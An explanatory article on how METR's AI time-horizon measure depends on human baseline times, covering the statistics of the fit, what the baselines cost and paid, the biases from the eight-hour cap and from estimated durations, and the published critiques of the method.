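# Human baselines for long tasks in AI time-horizon measurements: their cost and the uncertainty they leave

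## How human working time becomes a score for AI agents

The time horizon expresses an AI agent's ability as an amount of human working time. An AI agent is a language model connected to tools, so it can run commands, edit files and carry a task through many steps by itself. A task's length is the time a skilled person needs to complete it, and an agent's 50% time horizon is the task length at which its predicted chance of success is one half. An agent with a two-hour horizon should finish about half of the tasks that take a skilled person two hours.

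METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research), a nonprofit in Berkeley, California, introduced the measure in March 2025 and has charted the horizons of leading models since. According to the Indian Express article *How do you measure an AI boom?*, METR has about 30 staff and split off from another AI safety nonprofit in 2023. Private philanthropies provide most of its money, and the large AI companies give it free computing credits but no cash.

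Ordinary AI tests report the share of questions a model gets right. That percentage has no meaning outside the test, and once models score near 100% the test no longer separates them. In *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks*, METR's founding paper on the subject, Kwa, West and colleagues (2025) wanted a single scale for both GPT-2, a model from 2019, and the agents of 2025. Following a suggestion by the researcher Richard Ngo, they used the time people take to complete a task. METR's public announcement, *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), gave a reason to expect this to work, namely that agents often have the knowledge for each step but fail at stringing many steps together. The data supported this expectation fairly well. When Kwa and colleagues plotted the models' average success rate on a task against the logarithm of its human time, a straight line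 accounted for about 80% of the variation.

### From attempts to a task length

METR scores every model on the same suite of tasks, each with written instructions and a program that checks the result. The 2025 suite had 170 tasks. The shortest, such as picking the file most likely to hold a password, took about a second, and the longest took 30 hours. The January 2026 suite, Time Horizon 1.1 (TH1.1), has 228 tasks. Most of the tasks come from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity.

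METR first pays skilled people, called baseliners, to attempt tasks under conditions like the agent's. Each recorded attempt is a human baseline. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026), an independent reanalysis by two statisticians at Berkeley, puts the typical number at about four attempts per task in TH1.1. METR discards the failed attempts and takes the geometric mean of the successful times, which is the *n*th root of the product of the *n* times.

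If three people finish the same task in 1, 4 and 16 hours, the ordinary mean is 7 hours, and the slowest time dominates it. Doubling the slowest time would raise the mean to more than 12 hours, while doubling the fastest would barely change it. The geometric mean is 4 hours, and doubling any one of the three times raises it by the same 26%. This suits data in which people's times typically differ by a factor of two or four, rather than by two or four hours. Kwa and colleagues found that the times roughly fit this pattern (their logarithms follow a bell curve) and that the geometric mean predicted the success of AI models better than the ordinary mean.

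Dropping the failed attempts is harder to defend, as Kwa and colleagues acknowledged. They dropped them partly because estimating how the chance of success grows with time spent would take far more attempts per task. They also judged that many human failures had causes irrelevant to AI agents, such as boredom or a mismatch between the person's expertise and the task. But a task length based only on successful attempts tends to be too short, especially for long tasks, where often fewer than half of the baseliners succeeded.

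Some task lengths are set in other ways. Seven machine-learning tasks in the 2025 suite were set at eight hours by design. Baseliners worked for eight hours, and their average score became the passing threshold for agents. For tasks with no reliable successful baseline, METR estimates the duration from expert judgment or from indirect evidence, such as the time a tester needed. According to Nguyen and Fithian, 29% of TH1.1 tasks lack a valid measurement.

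### From task lengths to a horizon

Next the agent attempts every task several times. METR made about eight runs per task in 2025 and, according to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, the web page on which it keeps its results, now makes six. Each run counts as a success or a failure; where a task yields a graded score, a threshold set at human performance decides. A logistic curve, an S-shaped curve that runs between 0 and 1, then relates success to task length:

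P(success) = 1 / (1 + exp(−*b*(log *h* − log *t*)))

P(success) is the agent's chance of completing a task, and *t* is the task's length. The agent's 50% time horizon is *h*, and *b* is a positive number that sets how steeply the chance of success falls as tasks get longer. The function exp raises the constant e, about 2.718, to the power in the brackets, and log is its inverse, the natural logarithm. The human attempts have already set *t*, and logistic regression finds the values of *h* and *b* that make the agent's record of successes and failures most probable.

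When a task is as long as the horizon, *t* = *h*, so the difference of the logarithms is zero. Since exp(0) is 1, the formula gives 1/(1 + 1), or 50%. The difference is positive for shorter tasks, which raises the chance of success above 50%, and negative for longer tasks, which lowers it below 50%.

An invented suite of five tasks shows the fit at work. The agent makes eight runs on each.

| Task length | Successful runs out of 8 | Observed success rate | Fitted curve |
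|---|---|---|---|
| 5 minutes | 8 | 100% | 98% |
| 15 minutes | 7 | 88% | 92% |
| 1 hour | 5 | 63% | 62% |
| 4 hours | 2 | 25% | 19% |
| 16 hours | 0 | 0% | 3% |

The best fit has *h* = 86 minutes and *b* = 1.39. For the one-hour task, log 86 − log 60 is 0.36, which multiplied by 1.39 is 0.50, so the predicted success rate is 1/(1 + exp(−0.50)), or 0.62. No task in the suite takes 86 minutes, so the horizon is a point on the curve between the one-hour task, which the agent mostly completes, and the four-hour task, which it mostly fails. The same curve gives an 80% horizon of about 32 minutes. The gap between the 50% and 80% horizons is wider for real models, where Kwa and colleagues found 80% horizons four to six times shorter than 50% horizons.

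The real calculation also gives less weight to tasks that closely resemble each other. Many tasks come in families of near-variants, such as crossword puzzles of different sizes, and an agent that solves one variant will probably solve the others. METR therefore gives each task in a family of *n* a weight of 1/√*n*, so a family of four counts as much as two unrelated tasks.

Kwa and colleagues adapted the method from item response theory, the statistics behind many school and aptitude tests. In item response theory, analysts infer the difficulty of each question from the answers, and the resulting ability scores have no natural unit. METR replaces the inferred difficulty with the logarithm of human time, which is the only reason the result is in minutes and hours. The Epoch Capabilities Index, a rival measure from the research group Epoch AI, does not make this substitution. It can combine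 many existing tests without requiring human labour, but a score of 150 does not correspond to anything outside the index.

The substitution also assumes that each doubling of human time makes a task harder for AI by the same amount. Nguyen and Fithian tested this against the results of 26 models by fitting a curve that allowed the amount to vary. Difficulty rose by nearly the same amount with each doubling over most of the range, but barely rose between 2 and 30 minutes. Progress from a 3-minute to a 30-minute horizon was therefore much easier than progress from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

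### The doubling time and its confidence interval

Kwa and colleagues plotted the logarithm of the horizon against the release date for twelve leading models and fitted a straight line. A straight line on this plot means exponential growth, and the doubling time is log 2 divided by the slope. Their slope was about 0.00335 per day in natural logarithms, so the doubling time was 0.693/0.00335, or 207 days. Over roughly six years, the horizon grew from 2 seconds for GPT-2 to 110 minutes for OpenAI's o3, which is nearly twelve doublings. As Nguyen and Fithian stress, release dates are not used to calculate the horizons, so nothing in the method forces the points onto a line.

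METR uses a resampling technique called the bootstrap to estimate how much the 207-day doubling time would change with a different sample of tasks. It draws task families at random from the suite, then tasks within those families, then runs within those tasks. It puts each item back before drawing the next, so some turn up more than once and others not at all. In the five-task example, one sample might include the one-hour task twice and omit the 16-hour task. METR then refits every horizon and the trend line on the new sample, and repeats the procedure 10,000 times. The 95% confidence interval is the range that holds the middle 95% of the results. For the doubling time, it runs from 166 to 240 days.

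The intervals for single models are much wider than this. But a sample that happens to contain easy tasks raises all the models' horizons together, which shifts the trend line up and leaves its slope largely unchanged. Kwa and colleagues therefore trusted the doubling time more than the horizon of any particular model.

The length of each task stays fixed through all 10,000 rounds. If two people finished a task, one in 3 hours and the other in 12, the calculation treats its length as exactly 6 hours. It does the same for a task that twenty people finished in close to 6 hours, and for one whose length an expert guessed to be 6 hours. ErnestScribbler (2026) makes the same objection in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, a reanalysis on the forum LessWrong. Kwa and colleagues tested noise in the lengths separately, by multiplying each length by a random factor and seeing how far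 their forecast of a one-month horizon moved, but the interval of 166 to 240 days does not include that noise. Errors in the lengths can shift the horizons, and they can also distort the trend if they grow or shrink systematically with task length.

### What the horizon does not measure

A two-hour horizon refers to tasks that take a person two hours. Agents are typically several times faster on the tasks they complete. The horizon comes from a fitted curve, so it can be shorter than the longest task an agent has finished. The agent in the table, for example, completed a four-hour task twice but has a horizon of 86 minutes. Epoch AI's *METR Time Horizons* opens by describing the horizon, in effect, as the longest task an agent has finished, but then explains the curve fit correctly.

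The 50% success rate is an average over very different tasks. METR illustrates this with GPT-5, which had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes on the earlier suite. Among tasks of 90 minutes to 3 hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on around a third, failed every time on another third, and had results that varied from run to run on the rest.

An eight-hour horizon also does not mean that an agent can do a day of someone's job. METR compares its baseliners, who start each task without background, to new hires or freelance contractors. An employee who knows the project may need far less time. The tasks are well specified and a program can score them, whereas most jobs involve other people and goals that no program can check. The horizon may be much longer or shorter in other fields. Repetition does not make a task longer. A thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems count as a one-hour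 task done a thousand times, because a thousand people could divide them up. METR's typical long task is more like debugging a complex system, where each repair exposes the next fault.

### Where the scale ends

Kwa and colleagues note that establishing a horizon of about *t* requires many tasks of length *t* that the agent completes about half the time. The five-task suite shows what happens without enough of them. If a stronger agent completes the three shortest tasks in every run, the four-hour task in seven of eight runs and the 16-hour task in five of eight, its fitted horizon is 22 hours, longer than any task in the suite. One more success on the 16-hour task raises it to 38 hours. If the agent succeeds in all forty runs, the fitted horizon has no upper limit, because a longer horizon always fits the results slightly better.

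Real measurements reached this range in early 2026. METR estimated the horizon of Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released that February, at 12 hours, with a confidence interval from 5 to 66 hours. *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) attributes the wide interval to the model's success on some of the hardest tasks in the suite, which left little evidence for an upper bound on its ability. Since May 2026, METR's results page has carried a notice that measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with its current tasks. Measuring longer horizons requires longer tasks, and for each one METR must either time a person working on it for days or estimate how long it would take.

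## 2024 to March 2025: the first paid baselines

When METR assembled its first task suite, it already had to choose between timing people and estimating how long they would take. For the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues took tasks from three collections and used just over 800 human baselines, totaling 2,529 hours of work. Almost all of those hours went into 558 attempts, averaging about four and a half hours each, at tasks that take a minute or more. The other 249 attempts were at tasks that take seconds.

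| Collection | Tasks | Task length | Who made the attempts | How METR set the length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SWAA | 66 | 1 to 30 seconds | METR employees | Successful times |
| HCAST (part of it) | 97 | 1 minute to 30 hours | Outside contractors | Successful times for most tasks, estimates for 21 |
| RE-Bench | 7 | 8 hours | Outside contractors | Fixed in advance |

### The three collections

METR wrote the shortest tasks, called Software Atomic Actions (SWAA), for the paper itself. Each is a single step in a developer's work, such as choosing a file, deciding which team should handle an alert or completing one word of code. METR's employees timed themselves in a custom web application because the usual set-up adds seconds or tens of seconds to each measurement, too much for a task that takes two seconds. The clock started after the person had read the general instructions and stopped when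 they gave an answer. Each task received three or four attempts, and 236 of the 249 attempts succeeded. METR had begun with 71 tasks and dropped the five that more than one person failed.

SWAA made it possible to measure models from before 2023, which fail almost everything longer than a minute. Without these models, the trend rests on about two years of data. A METR researcher described an early version of the graph in a reply to *Notes on the Long Tasks METR paper, from a HCAST task contributor*, a forum post by someone who had written one of the longer tasks. That version used only HCAST tasks and a few models released within six months of each other, and extending its trend by twelve months gave a confidence interval from 30 minutes to 2 years. The short tasks cost little to time and made the trend estimate more stable, but they don't show how long the longest tasks take.

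Most of the difficulties with timing people arose in HCAST (Human-Calibrated Autonomy Software Tasks), which covers software engineering, machine learning, cybersecurity and general reasoning. The 97 tasks that Kwa and colleagues used belong to 46 families. One nine-minute task is to fix a bug in the input files of a molecular simulation. An eight-hour task is to rewrite parts of a program for a graphics processor so that it tests trading strategies thirty times faster.

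Contractors attempted the HCAST tasks in the same computing environment as the AI agents, and each had a target score. METR recorded their screens and audio so that reviewers could check for cheating. Kwa and colleagues kept 286 of about 460 attempts as successful baselines. They removed failed attempts and those with other problems, such as the use of forbidden AI tools.

RE-Bench (Research Engineering Benchmark) consists of open-ended problems in machine-learning research. In one, the solver receives a language model whose internal representations of words are in the wrong order and must recover as much of the model's performance as possible. Because such problems have no natural finishing point, METR fixed their length at eight hours and used the average human score as the pass mark.

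Any error in the human data therefore affects the pass mark instead of the task length. RE-Bench baseliners could use AI tools, which Kwa and colleagues acknowledge may have raised the baseliners' scores. A pass mark that is too high makes the agents look weaker than they are.

### Recruitment, pay and cost

The contractors had about five years of relevant experience on average, and most had attended one of the world's top 100 universities, but METR did not insist on credentials. *Contractor Software Engineers*, an undated METR advertisement probably from the winter of 2024–25, invited anyone who could do well on a sample task. METR expected the sample task to take between 15 minutes and 8 hours, and paid applicants for that too. Contractors worked remotely and chose their own hours, but had to complete at least 16 hours of work by the end of January. They could search the internet but not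 use language models. They could stop the clock for breaks, and METR expected them to work swiftly while it ran.

METR advertised a recently raised wage of $100 an hour, and very skilled people could earn more. Anyone who completed a task also received $50 for each hour that baseliners took on average, and the fastest successful person received a further $100 for each of those hours. If baseliners average six hours on a task, someone who completes it in six hours earns $600 in wages and a $300 bonus, and the fastest person's bonuses total $900. Someone who works for six hours and fails usually earns only the $600, but if everyone fails, the baseliners share the speed bonus. RE-Bench used the same pool of people and much the same incentives, though on tasks with graded scores the larger bonus went to the highest score instead of the fastest time.

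One of the paper's authors, replying to the HCAST contributor, put METR's spending on baselines at more than $150,000, excluding payments to task writers and the software for running the baselines. David Rein, a METR researcher who led the work on HCAST, gave a rougher estimate in Filan's *47 - David Rein on METR Time Horizons*, a podcast interview from September 2025. He guessed that the HCAST baselines had cost between tens of thousands and the low hundreds of thousands of dollars, and said that creating the tasks cost more than timing people on them.

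Failed attempts raise the cost of each usable completion time. If half the attempts at an eight-hour task fail after a full day's work, METR pays for sixteen hours, or $1,600 before bonuses, for each successful time it records. Rein told Filan that long tasks have fewer baselines because they need more specialised people, who charge more, and because attempts fail more often.

In a METR (2026) note on the limits of the method, one of the paper's main authors recalled that creating tasks and timing people were both "super expensive". The team therefore did as little of each as it could while still reaching a robust result. Cost also affected the design of the tasks. Few of them penalize a single mistake, partly because METR wanted to keep the baselines affordable.

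### Timed and estimated durations

Kwa and colleagues had human baselines for 148 tasks and used researchers' estimates for 21, all of them in HCAST. (These add up to 169, one fewer than the paper's stated total of 170.) The estimates cover 12% of the suite, but the 148 tasks with baselines include all 66 SWAA tasks and the seven RE-Bench tasks. That leaves about 75 HCAST tasks of a minute or more whose length METR computed from people's successful times, with an average of nearly four successful baselines each. More than a fifth of HCAST durations are therefore estimates, and these are concentrated among the longer tasks, most of which have no baseline, according to METR's 2026 note.

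One task that Rein believed had only an estimated human time involves MD5, an old algorithm that turns any file into a short code. The solver must find two inputs that give the same code in a modified version of MD5. Published attacks work on the standard version, but the solver has to know which attack to use and how to adapt it.

Someone had completed each of METR's tasks at least once, so METR knew they were all possible. Many of those attempts were by its own staff or under looser conditions, so METR left them out of the baseline figures. Some still influenced its estimates, which drew on the lengths of similar tasks and the times from quality-assurance runs.

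A quality-assurance run tests a task for defects, such as a missing file or a loophole that would let an agent cheat. METR's *Quality Assurance*, a page of its guide for task writers, describes the run as an attempt by a person with the same resources as an AI agent. The rules in METR's *Bounty*, a call for tasks that was current in early 2024, excluded the task's author and anyone else with special knowledge of the solution from doing the run. But the testers timed themselves. They worked at a normal pace, over several days if necessary, and paused the timer for breaks and for writing notes. A baseliner competing for a speed bonus would probably finish the same task sooner.

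METR also paid task writers more for longer tasks. The base payment was three times the estimated cost of having a person do the work, so a ten-hour task at $100 an hour earned its writer $3,000. A task with other qualities that METR wanted might earn $4,500. The writer could share the money with the tester.

No baseliner completed the task described in the forum post, so METR's estimate depended mainly on the hours the tester reported. The contributor, who wrote the post, had recruited the tester, and both earned more if the reported number was higher. The contributor writes that they reported honestly, but METR was relying on that honesty. METR's data also list 18 hours for the easy version of the task and 10 hours for the hard version, which the contributor cites as a particular reason to distrust the estimates.

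### Why the recorded lengths of long tasks come out too short

In its call, METR asked for tasks that would take a professional at least six hours, and more than twenty in some cases, but it paid baseliners for at most eight hours per task. Where this limit held, a task's timed duration, as a mean of baseline times, could not exceed eight hours, however long the task really took.

The limit also affects tasks whose recorded length is well below eight hours. Suppose five people attempt a task that would take them 4, 6, 9, 14 and 20 hours.

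| Person | Time needed | Result at the eight-hour limit | Time METR uses |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 hours | Completed | 4 hours |
| B | 6 hours | Completed | 6 hours |
| C | 9 hours | Unfinished | None |
| D | 14 hours | Unfinished | None |
| E | 20 hours | Unfinished | None |

If all five could work until they finished, the geometric mean of their times would be 9.0 hours. METR would have only the times of A and B, so it would record their geometric mean of 4.9 hours, just over half the true length. A reader could not tell from that number alone whether this was a task that only two people attempted and both completed.

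People who give up can shorten the recorded length further. If B quits after five hours, only A's time counts, and the recorded length drops to four hours.

The pay gave baseliners a reason to quit long tasks they were unlikely to finish. For example, a baseliner three hours into a task that takes eight hours on average might see a 20% chance of completing it in the five hours left. At the advertised rates, staying would bring $500 in wages plus a 20% chance of a $400 success bonus, an expected $580. Switching to five one-hour tasks that the baseliner was sure to complete would bring $500 in wages and $250 in success bonuses, plus a chance of speed bonuses. Quitting would therefore earn at least $170 more on average.

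Kwa and colleagues acknowledge that their payments encouraged contractors to guess quickly or give up early and move to tasks with better expected earnings. Guessing can also distort the task lengths, since a lucky guess counts as a very fast success.

The HCAST contributor illustrates the effect of the time limit with two imaginary tasks. One takes people from 1 to 10 hours and the other from 1 to 100 hours, with all times in each range equally likely. If everyone stops at eight hours, the successful times on both tasks are spread evenly between 1 and 8 hours, so both get a recorded length of about 4 hours. Without the limit, their geometric means would be about 4.8 and 39 hours. About 78% of people would succeed on the shorter task and 7% on the longer, but METR's calculation doesn't use success rates, even though these were often below half on the real long tasks.

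METR dropped failed attempts partly because many failed for reasons other than the difficulty of the task. Rein told Filan that these included problems with the computing environment. Dropping such failures is reasonable when they affect fast and slow workers about equally, because the remaining times are still typical. The same reason doesn't justify dropping attempts that reached the eight-hour limit, because that limit removes only slow workers. Survival analysis, a statistical method from medicine, could include these attempts by treating a failure after eight hours as evidence that the task takes that person more than eight hours. According to the 2026 note, this would increase the measured task lengths.

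### A time horizon for people

In one calculation, Kwa and colleagues included the failed attempts. They fitted the same kind of curve to the baseliners' successes and failures as they used for AI agents. The resulting time horizon was about 1.5 hours, although on one natural reading a person who has eight hours to work should have a horizon of eight hours. Taken literally, the result would mean that OpenAI's o3, with its horizon of 110 minutes, had already overtaken skilled professionals.

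Kwa and colleagues considered the figure artificially low because so many of the failures seemed to result from the payment scheme. They warned against comparing it directly with the horizons of AI models, which have no better-paid task to move on to.

Errors in the task lengths may also account for some of the gap, because the human horizon uses the same recorded lengths as the AI horizons. In the five-person example, three people fail a task that really takes 9 hours, but the calculation treats it as a 4.9-hour task. Recorded lengths that are too short therefore reduce both human and AI horizons.

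How reliable the recorded lengths are depends on why people failed. The successful times may still be fairly representative if most of those who failed quit because another task paid better, but the recorded lengths are too short if most needed more time than they had. METR's records do not establish which reason was more common. Its reviewers saw people give up on tasks that seemed within their abilities, often without a clear reason.

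### Errors in opposite directions

For these reasons, Kwa and colleagues were less confident in the lengths of the longer tasks, and noted that they might be underestimating the pace of AI progress. Only the newest models complete many long tasks, so if the lengths assigned to those tasks are too short, the newest models' time horizons are underestimated the most and the trend looks flatter than it is.

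Errors in the short tasks could have a similar effect. METR staff watched recordings of 50 baselines and found that on tasks of 5 to 15 minutes, people often spent between a quarter and three quarters of their time reading the instructions or working out how to submit an answer. The recorded times for short tasks therefore overstate how long the work itself takes, which raises the horizons of older models.

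The estimated durations may be too long. The HCAST contributor points out that the tasks with estimates tend to be the harder ones, and that writers and testers had a financial reason to exaggerate their length. The timed tasks tend to be easier, and their durations tend to be too short. Progress could therefore look faster than it is as models advance from the timed tasks to the estimated ones.

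In 2025 the estimates made little difference to the trend. When the contributor repeated METR's analysis without the estimated tasks, the forecast for when AI would handle month-long tasks barely changed. This may be because most of these tasks were too hard for any agent at the time. When an agent with a one-hour horizon fails a task, the fitted curve is almost the same whether the task's length is 10 hours or 18. The contributor warned that the errors might matter more for the next year's agents. According to the 2026 note, METR researcher Tom Cunningham raised a related concern that, because most of the longer tasks have no baselines, a consistent error in their estimated lengths could lead METR to misjudge how much AI progress sped up in 2025.

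## 2025: whether the recorded durations could be trusted

Some errors in the recorded task lengths change the time horizons but not how fast they grow. If METR had recorded every task at twice its true length, for example, every horizon would be twice as long as it should be, but the doubling time would still be right.

Forecasts depend much more on how fast the horizon grows than on its current level, as Kwa and colleagues showed with o1, an OpenAI model from late 2024. Its horizon of 39 minutes was eight doublings short of one working month, or 167 hours. At 218 days per doubling, the rate they used for this example, eight doublings take 4.8 years. Halving o1's horizon would add one doubling, or 0.6 years, while doubling the doubling time would add 4.8 years. METR's March 2025 announcement similarly said that a tenfold error in the level would move the arrival date by only about two years.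 This holds only if the errors are of similar size on short and long tasks.

### Estimated lengths on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified is a widely used test in which AI models fix real problems from large open-source software projects such as Django. METR could apply its method to this test without timing anyone, because OpenAI had already collected time estimates for the tasks. Annotators had sorted the tasks into four time bands by estimating how long each would take an engineer who had spent a few hours getting to know the code. METR set each task's length to the geometric mean of its band's limits.

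Kwa and colleagues then calculated horizons on SWE-bench Verified for six models from late 2023 and 2024. The horizons again grew exponentially, but they doubled about every 70 days. METR's headline doubling time of 207 days covers the years since 2019, so it is fairer to compare with the 2024 models on METR's own suite. Their horizons doubled every 143 days, still about twice as long as on SWE-bench Verified.

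To check the annotators' estimates, METR had baseliners attempt six of the tasks.

| Annotators' band | Length METR assigned | Baseliners' times | Average baseliner time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under 15 minutes | 3.9 minutes | 8, 26, 67 and 84 minutes | 33 minutes |
| 1 to 4 hours | 120 minutes | Between 2 and 3 hours | 132 minutes |

The annotators' estimates were about right for the longer tasks but eight times too short for the easy ones. If an older model's horizon equals the length of the typical easy task and a newer model's equals that of the typical longer task, the horizon grows from 33 to 132 minutes in baseliners' time, which is two doublings. It grows from 3.9 to 120 minutes in the annotators' estimates, which is nearly five. The estimates therefore make the same progress look about two and a half times as fast, which is more than enough to explain the gap between doubling times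 of 70 and 143 days.

The six models' horizons fit this explanation. When annotators' estimates replace METR's task lengths, the horizons of the two weakest models shrink the most, and the strongest model's horizon does not shrink.

| Model | Horizon on METR's suite | Horizon on SWE-bench Verified |
|---|---|---|
| Claude 3 Opus | 6.4 minutes | 0.8 minutes |
| GPT-4 (November 2023 version) | 8.6 minutes | 1.2 minutes |
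| GPT-4o | 9.2 minutes | 6.0 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (first version) | 18 minutes | 5.9 minutes |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (second version) | 29 minutes | 17 minutes |
| o1 | 39 minutes | 51 minutes |

Four easy tasks, with times that differ by a factor of ten, are too few to determine how large the correction should be. METR presented the result as support for its main finding. It does support exponential growth, but it is a much weaker check on the growth rate, because using estimated rather than timed durations could by itself change the doubling time by a factor of two. METR's own suite also relied on estimates, though mostly for its longer tasks.

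### How familiarity with the code changes a task's length

The annotators' guesses may have been reasonable for the engineer they had in mind, who knew the code, whereas METR's baseliners were seeing it for the first time. Kwa and colleagues measured how much familiarity with the code matters, using five problems from METR's own software, one of which they split in two. The staff who maintained the software had fixed the problems as part of their normal work. Outside contractors then attempted four of them, and the staff graded the results. A grade of 1 meant that the staff would accept the fix as it stood, 0.75 that it had only trivial flaws, and 0.25 that it needed changes before they would accept it.

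| Problem | Staff time | Contractor time | Contractor's grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 5 minutes | 81 minutes | 1 |
| 8 | 20 minutes | 113 minutes | 0.25 |
| 9, second part | 5 minutes | 69 minutes (on a slight variant) | 1 |
| 11 | 5 minutes | 93 minutes | 0.75 |

Contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the staff. Someone who maintains a program remembers similar faults and knows which file to open and what the organisation wants from the fix, all of which a newcomer has to work out. The contractors were also unfamiliar with the tools in use and had to find out, for example, what the data-management program DVC was.

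Much of this learning takes about the same time whether the repair is large or small, so it lengthens short tasks proportionally more than long ones. Problem 8 took the staff four times as long as problem 1, but it took the contractors only 1.4 times as long. The contractor's fix for problem 8 was not yet acceptable, so a full solution would have taken longer. The same effect could explain why the annotators and baseliners disagreed about the easy SWE-bench tasks but agreed about the longer ones.

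Kwa and colleagues also ran three AI models on the problems, and the contractors' times predicted the results better than the staff's times did. Problem 11, which only required short comments in ten files, took staff five minutes and a newcomer an hour and a half. The models failed it in all of about 30 runs. A model with a 39-minute horizon should easily complete a five-minute task, so the failures are less surprising if the newcomer's time is used. Kwa and colleagues concluded that a time horizon corresponds better to the work of a person without background knowledge. Their evidence comes from a handful of problems, but it supports METR's decision to time outsiders, who are as new to the code as the agents are.

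The tasks in METR's suite require little background, so the gap between insiders and outsiders should be smaller there, but it doesn't disappear. In the 50 recordings that METR's staff reviewed, baseliners spent more than a quarter of their time reminding themselves of relevant facts, such as how to redirect network traffic from one port to another.

Changing the information people have about a task can make it take them longer but make it easier for an AI. Kwa and colleagues modified a task that asks for a fact from a collection of documents, giving the files meaningless names and no longer saying which report held the answer. The human time rose from 24 to 53 minutes, but o1's success rate also rose, from 34% to 50%. The original instructions referred to an "AR report", but the file name used "ARA report", so the model often searched for the exact phrase, found nothing and guessed. Without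 the phrase, it searched more widely. More careful timing would not remove this mismatch between human time and difficulty for an AI, because both human times may be accurate.

### The sensitivity analysis

For the March 2025 paper, Kwa and colleagues at METR also tested how much their forecast of when AI would reach a one-month horizon depended on their data and methods. For each source of uncertainty, they made 10,000 random changes to the data and recorded the forecast date each time. They resampled the tasks, the agents' runs and the models, and tried ten combinations of settings for weighting the tasks and fitting the curves. They also multiplied every task length by a random factor whose spread matched the variation in real baseline times.

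The central forecast was mid-2029, with an 80% interval about two years wide. Noise in the task lengths had very little effect, according to METR's January 2026 note.

This result is less reassuring than it seems, because the test gave each task its own independent error. Some durations became too long and others too short, so the errors largely cancelled across a whole suite. The eight-hour limit on METR's baselines shortens the recorded durations of many long tasks at once, so the errors it causes do not cancel.

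For tasks with at least two baselines, Kwa and colleagues repeated the analysis using only the fastest person's time, and again using only the slowest. In another check, they used only baseliners in whose abilities they had great confidence. The results stayed largely the same. But most of the longer tasks had no baseline, so comparing fast and slow baseliners could not test those tasks' durations.

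In the note, METR offered an argument that does cover errors related to length. The tasks span a factor of roughly 10,000 in length, so even a consistent error would not change the doubling time much. A rough calculation supports this for the full period from GPT-2 to o3, in which horizons doubled nearly twelve times. Suppose the recorded lengths are right for the shortest tasks but fall further below the true ones as tasks get longer, until o3's true horizon is twice the recorded one. The same period then contains one extra doubling, and the doubling time falls from 207 days to about 191.

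The same error matters far more over a shorter period. If recorded horizons grow from one hour to four, they have doubled twice. If the four-hour horizon should really be eight hours, they have doubled three times, and the doubling time is a third shorter. Growth over a single year can therefore remain in doubt even if the six-year trend is fairly secure.

The forecast depends heavily on which of the two trends is extended. Extending only the 2024–2025 trend brings the one-month horizon forward to around 2027, but Kwa and colleagues had little confidence in that trend because it depended on seven leading models. They attributed most of their uncertainty to possible future changes in the trend and to whether the tasks resemble real work, neither of which their analysis covered.

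### Time horizons outside METR's suite

In July 2025, METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?* looked for the same growth in nine existing AI benchmarks. METR combined published scores with whatever it could learn about human times, and classified each benchmark by its baselines. Some had full baselines, meaning that people had attempted every task. Others had partial baselines, meaning approximate annotations or human data on a random sample, and the rest had only estimated durations.

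The human times came from very different sources.

| Benchmark | What it tests | Source of the human times |
|---|---|---|
| METR's 2025 suite | Software and research | Baselines for most tasks, estimates for about 24 of 170 |
| SWE-bench Verified | Software repairs | OpenAI's annotators |
| OSWorld | Using a computer through its screen | Length of demonstrations, adjusted for human failures |
| WebArena | Using websites | Published records of activity |
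| MATH | Contest mathematics | A METR researcher's own attempts at sample questions |
| Mock AIME | Harder contest mathematics | Estimates based on the exam's time limit |

Despite this, many of the trends looked alike. In mathematics, science questions and programming, the best models had horizons of roughly 50 to 200 minutes, which doubled every two to six months. METR's own suite was in the middle, with a horizon of about 100 minutes and a doubling time of about four months since 2024. Horizons for using a computer were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at similar rates. Tesla's self-driving software improved much more slowly, doubling about every 20 months, though METR measured it with an entirely different method. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential on any of the benchmarks.

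For many benchmarks, METR had only a model's overall score, which does not show how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. It therefore assumed the average rate of decline from its own suite, where each doubling of task length multiplies the odds of failure by about 1.8, and calculated the one horizon that would produce the observed score given the task lengths. On METR's suite, this estimate was usually within 25% of the full calculation. On LiveCodeBench, a set of programming problems, it overstated the growth in horizons because success there falls much more steeply with length.

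Estimated lengths can strongly affect a trend, as they do for Mock AIME. The American exam it is based on has 15 questions and lasts 180 minutes. The METR researcher, who had taken the exam four times, assumed that the longest question takes five times as long as the shortest, which gives lengths from about 5 to 24 minutes. He then adjusted for the chance that a strong student answers correctly, which he put at 98% for the first question and 10% for the last. If the adjustment divides each length by the chance of success, as METR did for OSWorld, the last question becomes almost four hours long. A model's progress from the easiest question to the hardest then counts as 5.6 doublings, up from 2.3 before the adjustment.

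Counting human failures is reasonable, and it avoids a bias in METR's main method, which ignores them. But most of the spread in these lengths comes from assumed success rates, so the reported doubling time of about three months depends heavily on them. METR acknowledged that its trends were fairly sensitive to the distribution of task lengths and that readers should treat each benchmark's result as noisy, but it placed more weight on the agreement between benchmarks. That agreement makes it unlikely that exponential growth is peculiar to METR's baseliners, but the doubling times range from two to six months, which is too wide to confirm any particular one.

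### Witkin's objections to the baseliners

In *Against the METR graph*, an article for the AI publication Transformer, Nathan Witkin argued that these checks could not make the measurements trustworthy. He mainly criticized the human data from HCAST, which supplied most of the tasks longer than a minute. The HCAST team had recruited its 140 baseliners mainly through the professional contacts of METR's employees. Their 563 attempts produced only a few successful times per task. Witkin considered it unscientific to present the times of so few people, from one social network, as the time that "humans" need.

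He also objected to hourly pay, because a baseliner who works slowly earns more on each task. Only the fastest person received the speed bonus, so most had little chance of getting it. Witkin concluded that the recorded times were too long, and that METR was therefore overstating what AI models can do.

The incentive to work slowly is less clear than he suggests. A baseliner who finished early could start another task, keep earning the hourly wage and perhaps earn another success bonus. Working slowly would earn more only if there were too few tasks. The payments also encouraged people to give up early, which shortens the recorded lengths.

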